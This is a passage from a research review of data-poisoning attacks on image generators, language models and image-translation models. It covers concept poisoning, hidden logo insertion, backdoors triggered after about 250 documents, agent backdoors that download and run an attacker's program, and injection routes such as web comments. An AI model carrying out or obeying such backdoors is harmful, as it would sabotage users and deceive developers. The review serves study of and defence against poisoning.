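Here $F$ is the network that turns an image into the features on which the generator trains, $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption, but the generator receives features that resemble a cat's, together with the word "dog". Clean-label attacks on classifiers use the same idea in the form of feature collisions.

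With 50 such samples the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time on all four models. In one case, 50 samples made SDXL usually generate a cow when prompted for a car. Even with 25 samples, raters considered only 40% of the images that still showed the requested subject usable. One of these images showed a dog with six legs. The caption check now detected only 47% of the poisoned images, and removing those reduced the success rate by less than 4%.

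The attack also worked when the prompt put the dog in a rainforest or asked for it in the style of Van Gogh. When the researchers computed the changes with one model and used them against another, an attack with 200 samples still succeeded 72–90% of the time. After they poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, training it on another 200,000 clean images only lowered the success rate to 84%.

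The figure of about 100 samples depends heavily on how much clean data the model learns from. When Shan and colleagues added more clean images related to the target in the from-scratch setting, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the related clean images. If this ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 24,000 poisoned images for a concept with a 0.2% share, counting related words, because it has 1.2 million clean images. For "alien", the attacker would need about 1,400.

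Attacking the finished models took far fewer injected samples because these models were updated on only 100,000 new images. If a concept makes up 0.2% of those images, only about 200 relate to it. The much larger number of clean images from earlier training gave little protection, which suggests that the latest round of training matters most. If a company updates its model on tens of millions of images, that model would be considerably harder to attack than these experiments imply.

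### Spread to other prompts

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning one word also affects its neighbours. They call this "bleed-through". They measured it in SDXL by the distance between concepts in the text encoder's representation:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Success with 100 samples | Success with 300 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
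| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The error rate in the last row is no higher than that of a clean model, so distant concepts were unaffected. A user can't get around the attack by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a dog. The attack can also affect prompts that are related to the poisoned concept in ways the distance doesn't measure. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled paintings "by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt didn't mention fantasy.

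*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) describes attacks meant to stay hidden, which make a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produce an unsafe image. Five poisoned samples were enough to affect other prompts too, more strongly the closer they were in meaning to the target prompt. This spread is useful to someone who wants to sabotage a model, but here it could expose the attack, because users who never typed the target prompt could come across the unsafe image.

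Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin a whole model. Shan and colleagues poisoned increasing numbers of randomly chosen concepts in SDXL, using 100 samples for each. Poisoning 250 concepts raised FID from 15.0 to 39.6, worse than the 35.5 of a GAN from 2017. Even prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "seashell", produced visibly damaged images. At 500 concepts, FID was 47.4, close to the 49.4 of random noise.

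This collapse required many more poisoned samples than the attacks on single concepts. Attacking 250 concepts with 100 samples each means adding 25,000 images to 100,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 20%. An appendix to the paper gives the clean set as 50,000 images, which would make the rate 33%. The model trained from scratch is better evidence that a smaller share can cause this damage. Similar damage to that model took 500 poisoned concepts, or just under 5% of the training data if each again had 100 samples.

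### Logos and copyrighted pictures

Some attackers want particular content in otherwise good images, unlike saboteurs, who don't much care what the wrong picture looks like. Researchers have tested ways to insert such content mostly on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made models add a company's logo to the pictures they generate, without any trigger. They had noticed that a model learns to reproduce objects that recur in its training images if the captions don't mention them. After they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, it put the toy into a "cozy campfire scene" and every other picture they asked for. This may be because the captions describe everything in the pictures except the toy, so the model learns to treat the toy as part of pictures in general.

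The researchers used image-editing software to place logos where they would look natural, for instance on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. An attacker would publish the resulting collection on a dataset-sharing site. Although the images are altered copies, this is injection, because the attacker needs no access to anyone else's data. People who were shown 25 altered and 25 original images mixed together rejected few of the altered ones. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, rejected the altered images only slightly more often than the originals.

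The next table gives the percentage of generated images that contained the logo after fine-tuning on one of the two datasets tested. In the first column of results, the attack applied to every prompt. In the other two columns, the attacker tied the logo to a common phrase or to one kind of object.

| Share of training images with the logo | Any prompt | Prompts with "4K, high quality" | Prompts with "backpack" |
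| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Without a trigger, the logo appeared in about half as many outputs as the mixture argument predicts. The attacker has to supply a large part of the dataset, or all of it in the last row. This is plausible for someone who publishes a ready-made collection, but not for someone who slips images into a web-scale dataset. A small share of poisoned images has a much larger effect when the logo is tied to one word, as concept sparsity would suggest.

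The altered images don't depend on any particular model's features, so the method also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, a newer open model. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures from a poisoned one, the second model drew the logo too, so the poisoning can spread between models.

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants a company's model to reproduce it, so that they can sue the company. Because the picture itself would be easy to detect in the training set, the attacker splits it into about five elements and builds new images around each one, with captions that describe the element in a fixed phrase. None of these images closely resembles the original. A prompt that combines all the phrases can then lead the model to reassemble the picture.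 This prompt is a trigger that looks like an ordinary request, although people sometimes describe the attack as trigger-free.

Wang and colleagues added an average of 118 such images to clean sets of different sizes and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 5,000 clean images, 25% of the outputs for the trigger prompt were close copies of the target. This fell to 16% with 10,000 clean images, 4.6% with 30,000 and 1.1% with 60,000 (a poisoning rate of 0.2%). A fixed number of samples lost most of its effect as the clean data grew. In the language model experiments in the next section, by contrast, about 250 documents were enough at every scale tested. Even 1.1% may be enough for this attacker, who knows the prompt, can repeat it as often as necessary and needs only one good copy as evidence.

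These percentages come from a program that compares images and counts a similarity score above 0.5 as infringement, which is not how a court would decide the matter. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is also narrow, because it compares versions of a single model with different amounts of training. At a 10% poisoning rate, the share of copies rose from 18% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4 on one dataset, and from 9% to 33% on the other. In the Silent Branding experiments, FLUX produced the logo less often than SDXL, although differences in architecture and resolution make that comparison unreliable.

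### Machine-written captions

Most of these attacks rely on the developer using the captions that come with the images. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of 13 text-to-image models to see whether developers still do this. For three models, the documentation had no information about captions. For all the others released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, developers captioned training images with a vision-language model, which writes descriptions of images.

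Replacing captions with machine-written ones defeats the simple attack with false captions. If an attacker uploads a cat with the caption "dog", the captioning model replaces it with a caption that describes a cat. Nightshade's images can survive because they look like dogs to a person, and the captioning model also describes them as dogs. When Shan and colleagues replaced all captions with machine-written ones, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%.

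But Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's creators, write that samples of this type probably have little effect on models other than the one they were computed for. This is hard to reconcile with the 72–90% success across models reported in *Nightshade*. Those tests covered four models from 2023 or earlier and don't show how well the samples would work against newer architectures.

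Wu and colleagues' attack targets the captioning model that a developer uses to label training images. They make small changes to a picture of a statue so that the captioning model describes a cat, and the image generator then learns from a statue labelled "cat". The attack corrupted the output for the chosen prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX with 94–99% success. In one example, a request for a cow produced sunflowers. The altered samples were more effective than ordinary mismatched image-caption pairs.

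The attack is easiest when the attacker has a copy of the captioning model, a realistic condition because many developers use public models. It also succeeded over 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. Simple image transformations disrupt most of the changes, but the researchers could make the changes robust to them. Stronger cleaning with a diffusion model was a better defense, but it also made the captions worse.

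### Should artists use poisoning as protection?

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for people who don't want companies to train on their work. They released it as an app, which people downloaded 250,000 times in the first five days. Nightshade differs from two older tools, Glaze and Mist, which make small changes to an artist's pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them will fail to copy the artist's style. Those tools assume that most of the fine-tuning images are protected, and they have little effect on a large general model. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze to attack single concepts, it needed 800 samples.

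The argument for Nightshade is that artists' other ways of keeping their work out of training data are weak. Artists can join an opt-out list or put a notice on a website telling automated collectors to stay away, but companies can ignore both, and artists have no reliable way to find out. Poisoned images would give companies a reason to respect these requests, because training on the images would damage their models. A small number can do damage, so the images can work even if companies collect only a fraction of what artists upload. A company that discovers the damage may have to go back to an older version of its model, because methods for making large models forget particular data are still limited. If a company learns to detect the images and excludes them, the artists' work stays out of the training data, as they wanted.

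The last argument fails if companies can clean the images instead of leaving them out. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) shows that they can. Because the protection tools are public, anyone can make as many protected images as they like and train a network to recognise the changes. In the test, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and it also removed the changes. Foerster warns in a University of Cambridge announcement that "artists are still at risk" even when they use tools like Nightshade.

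*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) helps to explain why detection works so well. LightShed's network estimates the change that a tool has made to an image, and the program subtracts the estimate if it looks like a real change. Martin and colleagues found that both Glaze and Nightshade leave regular patterns that follow the content of the picture. Changes that looked like random noise would be difficult to detect this way. Applying one tool after the other made the patterns easier to detect, so artists who use both for extra safety may be reducing their protection.

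Removing the protection may not need a special program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected images to ordinary image-editing models with a short instruction to remove noise. In eight case studies, they found that this worked against six quite different kinds of protection, with better results than LightShed on images protected by Mist. More capable editing models removed the protection more effectively. The researchers also tried and failed to design protective changes that would resist this method. They did not test Nightshade, but its changes are of the same general kind.

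Companies have an advantage over artists because they can wait for a better way to remove the protection. An artist has to choose it before publishing a picture and can't update the copies that others have already saved. Shan and colleagues point out that any countermeasure must run on millions or billions of images, which costs money, but developers who already run a captioning model on every image bear a similar kind of cost. Nightshade probably still works against developers who don't check for it, and these may include some of the ones artists most object to.

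Poison that reaches a model affects everyone who uses it, including people who had no part in collecting the data, and it spreads to words that no artist chose to attack. Hobbyists and small open projects are less able to screen their data than large companies. The technique that illustrators use to protect their work can also be used to sabotage a competitor.

### Evidence from commercial models

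None of these experiments shows an effect on a deployed commercial image generator. Shan, Jang, Wang and their colleagues poisoned copies of open models that they trained themselves. Wu and colleagues attacked commercial captioning services, but they tested the resulting false captions on their own image generators.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could get enough samples into a commercial training set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, call it impractical to manipulate massive public datasets, citing Nightshade and the copyright attack as examples. They propose attacking small add-on files for image models instead. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that $1,000 would buy enough expired web domains to replace chosen images in a dataset of 400 million. In a simulation on their own copy of the data, the researchers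 used 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the total, to change how a CLIP model classified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. This shows that access can be cheap, but CLIP matches images with text and doesn't generate anything.

Outsiders would have trouble recognising a successful attack on a commercial model. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a model may draw odd hands or the wrong animal without having been poisoned. A convincing test would need the company's help, or planted images with an effect so specific that nothing else could explain it. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about their results before publication. Any tests those companies have run on their own models would be more informative than further experiments on old open models.

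## Injecting documents into the training data of language models

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. If an attacker does need a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe because they train on so much text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter (or weight), which is 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to write 260 million tokens and get all of them into the training set, and ten times as many for a model ten times as large.

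Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their experiments couldn't show whether extra clean text dilutes the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it hardly does.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations. They ran each of the 24 settings with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

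Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor makes the model write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them.

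The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse beyond that point.

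With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, when they had processed the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens:

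$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The next table compares this with the number of documents of the same length an attacker would need at a fixed rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
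| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

### Switching language, and fine-tuning

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from many stages of its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added passages to the data that switch from English to German after a trigger. This attack requires the model to keep writing sensibly, unlike the gibberish attack.

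The researchers varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

The number of poisoned samples required depended somewhat on how they were spread over the batches. When the researchers put more poison into each batch, up to half of it, the attack required more poisoned samples in total. With batches made up entirely of poison, the attack worked after four batches of 1,024 samples each, or about 4,100 samples. This was true whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

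Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been arranged, but Souly and colleagues found no clear pattern in three cases. Right after poisoning, phrases that only resembled the trigger sometimes activated one of the backdoors, but clean training soon made this rare. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore have an effect that is weaker by the end but harder to notice.

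The count also mattered more than the rate in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. There, the language switch passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. By a curve they fitted to these results, a hundred times more data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. (They warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation.)

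Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned samples at the lowest learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) and 20 at the highest. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of clean samples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero.

### Why the count matters more than the rate

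The mixture argument explains part of this result. Only the samples that contain the trigger determine how an ideal model responds to it, and no clean document contains a string that the attacker made up. An ideal model would therefore produce malicious output 100% of the time when it sees the trigger, however large the dataset. This is the extreme case of concept sparsity, in which extra clean text can't counteract the poison because none of it includes the trigger.

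The copyright attack on Stable Diffusion, by contrast, weakened as the clean dataset grew, possibly because its trigger consisted of ordinary descriptive phrases that clean captions can also contain.

The mixture argument describes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, so it can't explain why 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few. The threshold depends on how quickly training changes the weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned samples in one batch produce a single update, based on their average, while the same samples spread over a hundred batches produce a hundred updates, each of which can correct errors that remain after the previous ones. This would explain why dense batches used poisoned samples less efficiently, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and did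 not test it separately. In a real attack, a few hundred documents scattered through a web-scale dataset would rarely share a batch, so there would be almost as many poisoned updates as documents.

Another explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the larger amount of clean text. Souly and colleagues mention this, and it may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. The 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were each trained on datasets that differed in size by a factor of four, and 250 documents worked on all of them. Model size was fixed in those comparisons, so the extra clean text must have done little to weaken the attack.

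### Harder behaviours and later training

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues also pretrained only dense models, which use every weight for every token, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that many frontier models are far larger mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. It adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

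It is also uncertain whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, and the language switch almost disappeared. However, this training directly opposed the behaviour that the attack had taught, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could do that only by luck. In the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

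Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and a full sequence of later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, using three stages of clean training: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

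At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack survived all three stages. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without suspecting anything. With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, these figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

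Poisoning worked much better when the documents described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose than when they showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites response patterns but leaves beliefs intact. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out than conspicuous transcripts.

With 250 documents, the attack had a 0% success rate in all five settings that Hu and colleagues tried, even when they counted one hit in 32 attempts as a success. But their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain an eighth as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Their run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, on the largest model is a fairer comparison. In that run, the rare string triggered the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07%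 of single attempts.

These results don't show whether this attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest, each trained with a different amount of clean text. Success followed neither the number nor the share, and random variation could account for much of the difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. It is also unclear whether small amounts of poison failed to teach the behaviour or later training removed it, because a model can't act as an agent until it has learned the format.

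The evidence from fine-tuning is clearer. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 runs that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether an agent learned a hidden behaviour, and that no attack succeeded with fewer than 750. The number of poisoned examples thus seems to matter for harder behaviours too, but 250 doesn't seem to be enough for them.

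### Falsehoods without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim to anyone who asks about the subject may not need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce medical errors, yet they still did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. The researchers also built a program that checks a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

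*Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news report, describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned a model's training data with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation that ChatGPT had written for $5. Harmful output rose by almost 5%, a much smaller effect than a successful backdoor has. The researchers estimated that an attack on the largest models would cost less than $1,000. At the same price per article, $1,000 would buy 400,000 articles, 200 times as many, so the estimate appears to assume that an attacker needs more articles as the dataset grows.

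That assumption is reasonable here because false claims compete with true ones. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 correct statements about the dose of a drug and an attacker adds 250 false ones. The false statements make up 2.4% of the total, which falls to 1.2% if the developer doubles the amount of clean text. The attacker's best targets are subjects that people seldom write about. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest.

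In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined how later training affects injected claims. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short arguments for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the models gave a higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The next table gives the results for the largest model.

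| Share of poisoned tokens | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The poison clearly changed the pretrained model, even at the lowest rate, but most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models had stronger backdoors at the end of training. A plausible reason is that clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can weaken a general preference, but never includes the trigger. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different models and training methods.

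### From the web into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which described the attack through expired domains, also estimated, according to Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for language models. Wikipedia makes up much less of the newer Dolma 3, only 0.067% of its documents according to Graf and colleagues. Altering 6.5% of those documents would affect about 0.004% of the dataset, still a larger share than the poison in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

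Graf and colleagues looked for a route through ordinary websites and chose public comment sections. A comment has to pass several obstacles before it becomes training data. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in open datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with their own text in copies of the pages. In 71.9% of cases the new text survived the program that extracts the main text from a page. The filters for Dolma 3, which remove pages that look repetitive, foreign-language or low in quality, let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Together:

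$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. To place poison on 250 pages of the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed because the pages Common Crawl stores usually don't include the text of ads.

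The figure of 190,000 is probably too low for the gibberish attack because it is based on the assumption that one comment has as much effect as one poisoned document. The comments in the test averaged 37.5 words, and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of injected false claims.

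Changing a model's opinions this way would take far more effort. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest poisoning rate in the table corresponds to 520,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 comments. Getting that many into the dataset would require about 8 million attempts, and the resulting preference mostly disappears after fine-tuning.

These results come from a simulation, because Graf and colleagues did not want to harm real websites by posting on them. Many sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored copy, and commercial developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. On the other hand, an attacker could choose pages that are likely to pass the filters, or target a language with little text on the web, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the text.

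### Poison Fountain and similar campaigns

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is openly trying to poison language models. It asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead automated collectors to a nearly endless supply of bad training data. The data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed participant told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

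Landymore could not say how many websites would take part or how easily companies would filter out the material. No published measurement appears to show an effect on any trained model.

The 250-document result is a poor guide to what such a campaign could achieve. Poison Fountain's code has no trigger and competes with all the working code in the training set. Research on general damage points to the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law:

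$$\frac{P_{poisoned}}{P_{clean}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

In a simple theory, the exponent $a$ would be 2. A small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the loss is flat around its lowest point, it rises only with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data, whose influence is hard to separate from that of the poison.

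Halder and colleagues did not study activist campaigns, but their law implies that such a campaign would have to keep pace with the growth of the web text that companies collect. If the number of bad pages stays the same while the clean data grow tenfold, the damage falls by a factor of $10^a$, or a hundredfold in the simple theory. The campaign's material would also have to get past the companies' data filters.

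Other groups spread false stories instead of bad code. The Reddit community r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *AI poisoning* (2026), Wilkowski describes how Google's AI Overviews presented as real an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski doubts that such methods count as resistance to companies that exploit creative work.

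Neither case is evidence of a poisoned model. An AI search tool typically retrieves web pages when a user asks a question, so a false page can change the answer within hours without changing the model's weights, and the error can disappear once the page is removed. To show that the false claim came from training, someone would have to get the model to repeat it with search switched off, and preferably compare the model with an earlier version that didn't make the claim. The same Reddit posts could still end up in the training data of a later model, where they would compete with everything else written about the subject.

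## Altering paired samples so that the model learns a second task

Raindrops on a camera lens make it harder for a self-driving car's software to recognise what is in front of the car. Developers can use an image-translation model to remove the raindrops from each picture before the rest of the software processes it. In 2019 Ding and colleagues manipulated the training data of such a model to teach it a second task, turning red traffic lights green.

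A dishonest employee or an intruder in the company's systems or rented cloud could alter the training pairs to teach the model a second task. Ding and colleagues also consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned model and waits for companies to build on it.

### The traffic-light attack

The attacker picks some pairs at random. In the source image of each pair, the one with raindrops, the attacker pastes a red light at a random place. In the target image, the attacker pastes a green light at the same place. The rest of the pair stays as it was and still teaches the model to remove raindrops. After ordinary training on the whole dataset, the model $G$ has also learned a by-product task:

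$$G(\text{red light}) = \text{green light}$$

A developer who tries this model on a street with a red light may notice the change. Ding and colleagues therefore made a second version with a trigger, a cartoon picture that has to appear in the scene together with the light:

$$G(\text{red light} \mid \text{trigger}) = \text{green light}$$
$$G(\text{red light} \mid \text{no trigger}) = \text{red light}$$

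They suggest that a trigger could also be something normally found on a street, such as a sign reading "1st Ave". The lights would then change only where that sign is in view.

The triggered version needs two kinds of altered pairs. In a positive example, both images contain the trigger, but the light is red in the source image and green in the target image. The trigger is in both images so that the model doesn't learn to erase it. In a negative example, both images contain the same red light and neither contains the trigger. Ding and colleagues made half of the altered pairs positive and half negative.

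With positive examples alone, the attacker couldn't control which rule the model learns. "Red lights turn green" and "red lights turn green near the cartoon" fit those pairs equally well, and the first is simpler. The negative examples contradict the simpler rule. If a model trained on both kinds of example with squared-error loss ignored the trigger, its best choice would be to give every light the average of red and green, a muddy yellow that would be wrong in every altered pair. The model can get both kinds right only by using the trigger.

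Training programs often work on small random crops, and a crop from a positive example may show the light but not the cartoon trigger. Such a crop teaches the model to change lights even when the trigger is absent. Ding and colleagues used smaller training images for this version, so that the light and the trigger were more likely to fall within the same crop.

### Share of pairs and share of pixels

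Suppose an attacker alters 100 pairs in a dataset of 1,600, or 6.25%. With five lights per image, those pairs contain 500 red lights that turn green. In a triggered version with two lights per image, the 100 pairs would contain 200 lights and consist of 50 positive and 50 negative pairs.

The share of pixels that the attacker changes is much smaller. If $r$ is the share of pairs altered, $k$ the number of objects pasted into each image and $a$ the fraction of the image that one object covers, then

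$$\text{share of pixels} = r \times k \times a$$

In the untriggered attack on the raindrop model, $r$ was 6.25%, $k$ was 5 and the share of pixels was 0.103%, so each light covered about 0.33% of its image. In a 600 by 400 pixel image, that would be a rectangle of roughly 20 by 40 pixels.

The share of pairs that are altered determines how likely someone is to come across one when checking a sample of the data. Someone who opens 50 random pairs from this dataset has about a 96% chance of opening at least one altered pair, though they may not notice anything wrong with it. The share of pixels that are altered is a better guide to how much the second task disturbs the first, because the loss adds up errors over pixels and only a thousandth of the pixels belong to the pasted lights.

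### Results for images

Ding and colleagues attacked two image models. DeRaindrop removes raindrops and trains with a discriminator, like a GAN. RCAN turns a small or blurry image into a larger, sharper one (super-resolution) and trains without a discriminator. The researchers tested both models on vehicle-camera photographs of traffic lights and signs, taken from different datasets than the training pairs.

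They measured the results with two common scores for comparing images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the mean squared error between two images to decibels, and a higher value means a smaller error. For the intended task, the researchers calculated how far the poisoned model's score fell below a clean model's. For the by-product task, they used

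$$\Delta SSIM_{bp} = \frac{SSIM_{bp} - SSIM_o}{SSIM_{bp}}$$

Here $SSIM_o$ compares the object in the input with the object the attacker wants, and $SSIM_{bp}$ compares the object in the output with the object the attacker wants. The formula for PSNR has the same form.

| Model and second task | Pairs altered | Objects per image | Pixels altered | By-product change in SSIM | Loss of SSIM on intended task |
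| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeRaindrop, red light to green | 6.25% | 5 | 0.103% | 65.6% | 0.13% |
| DeRaindrop, red light to green with trigger | 6.25% | 2 | 0.441% | 61.5% | 0.35% |
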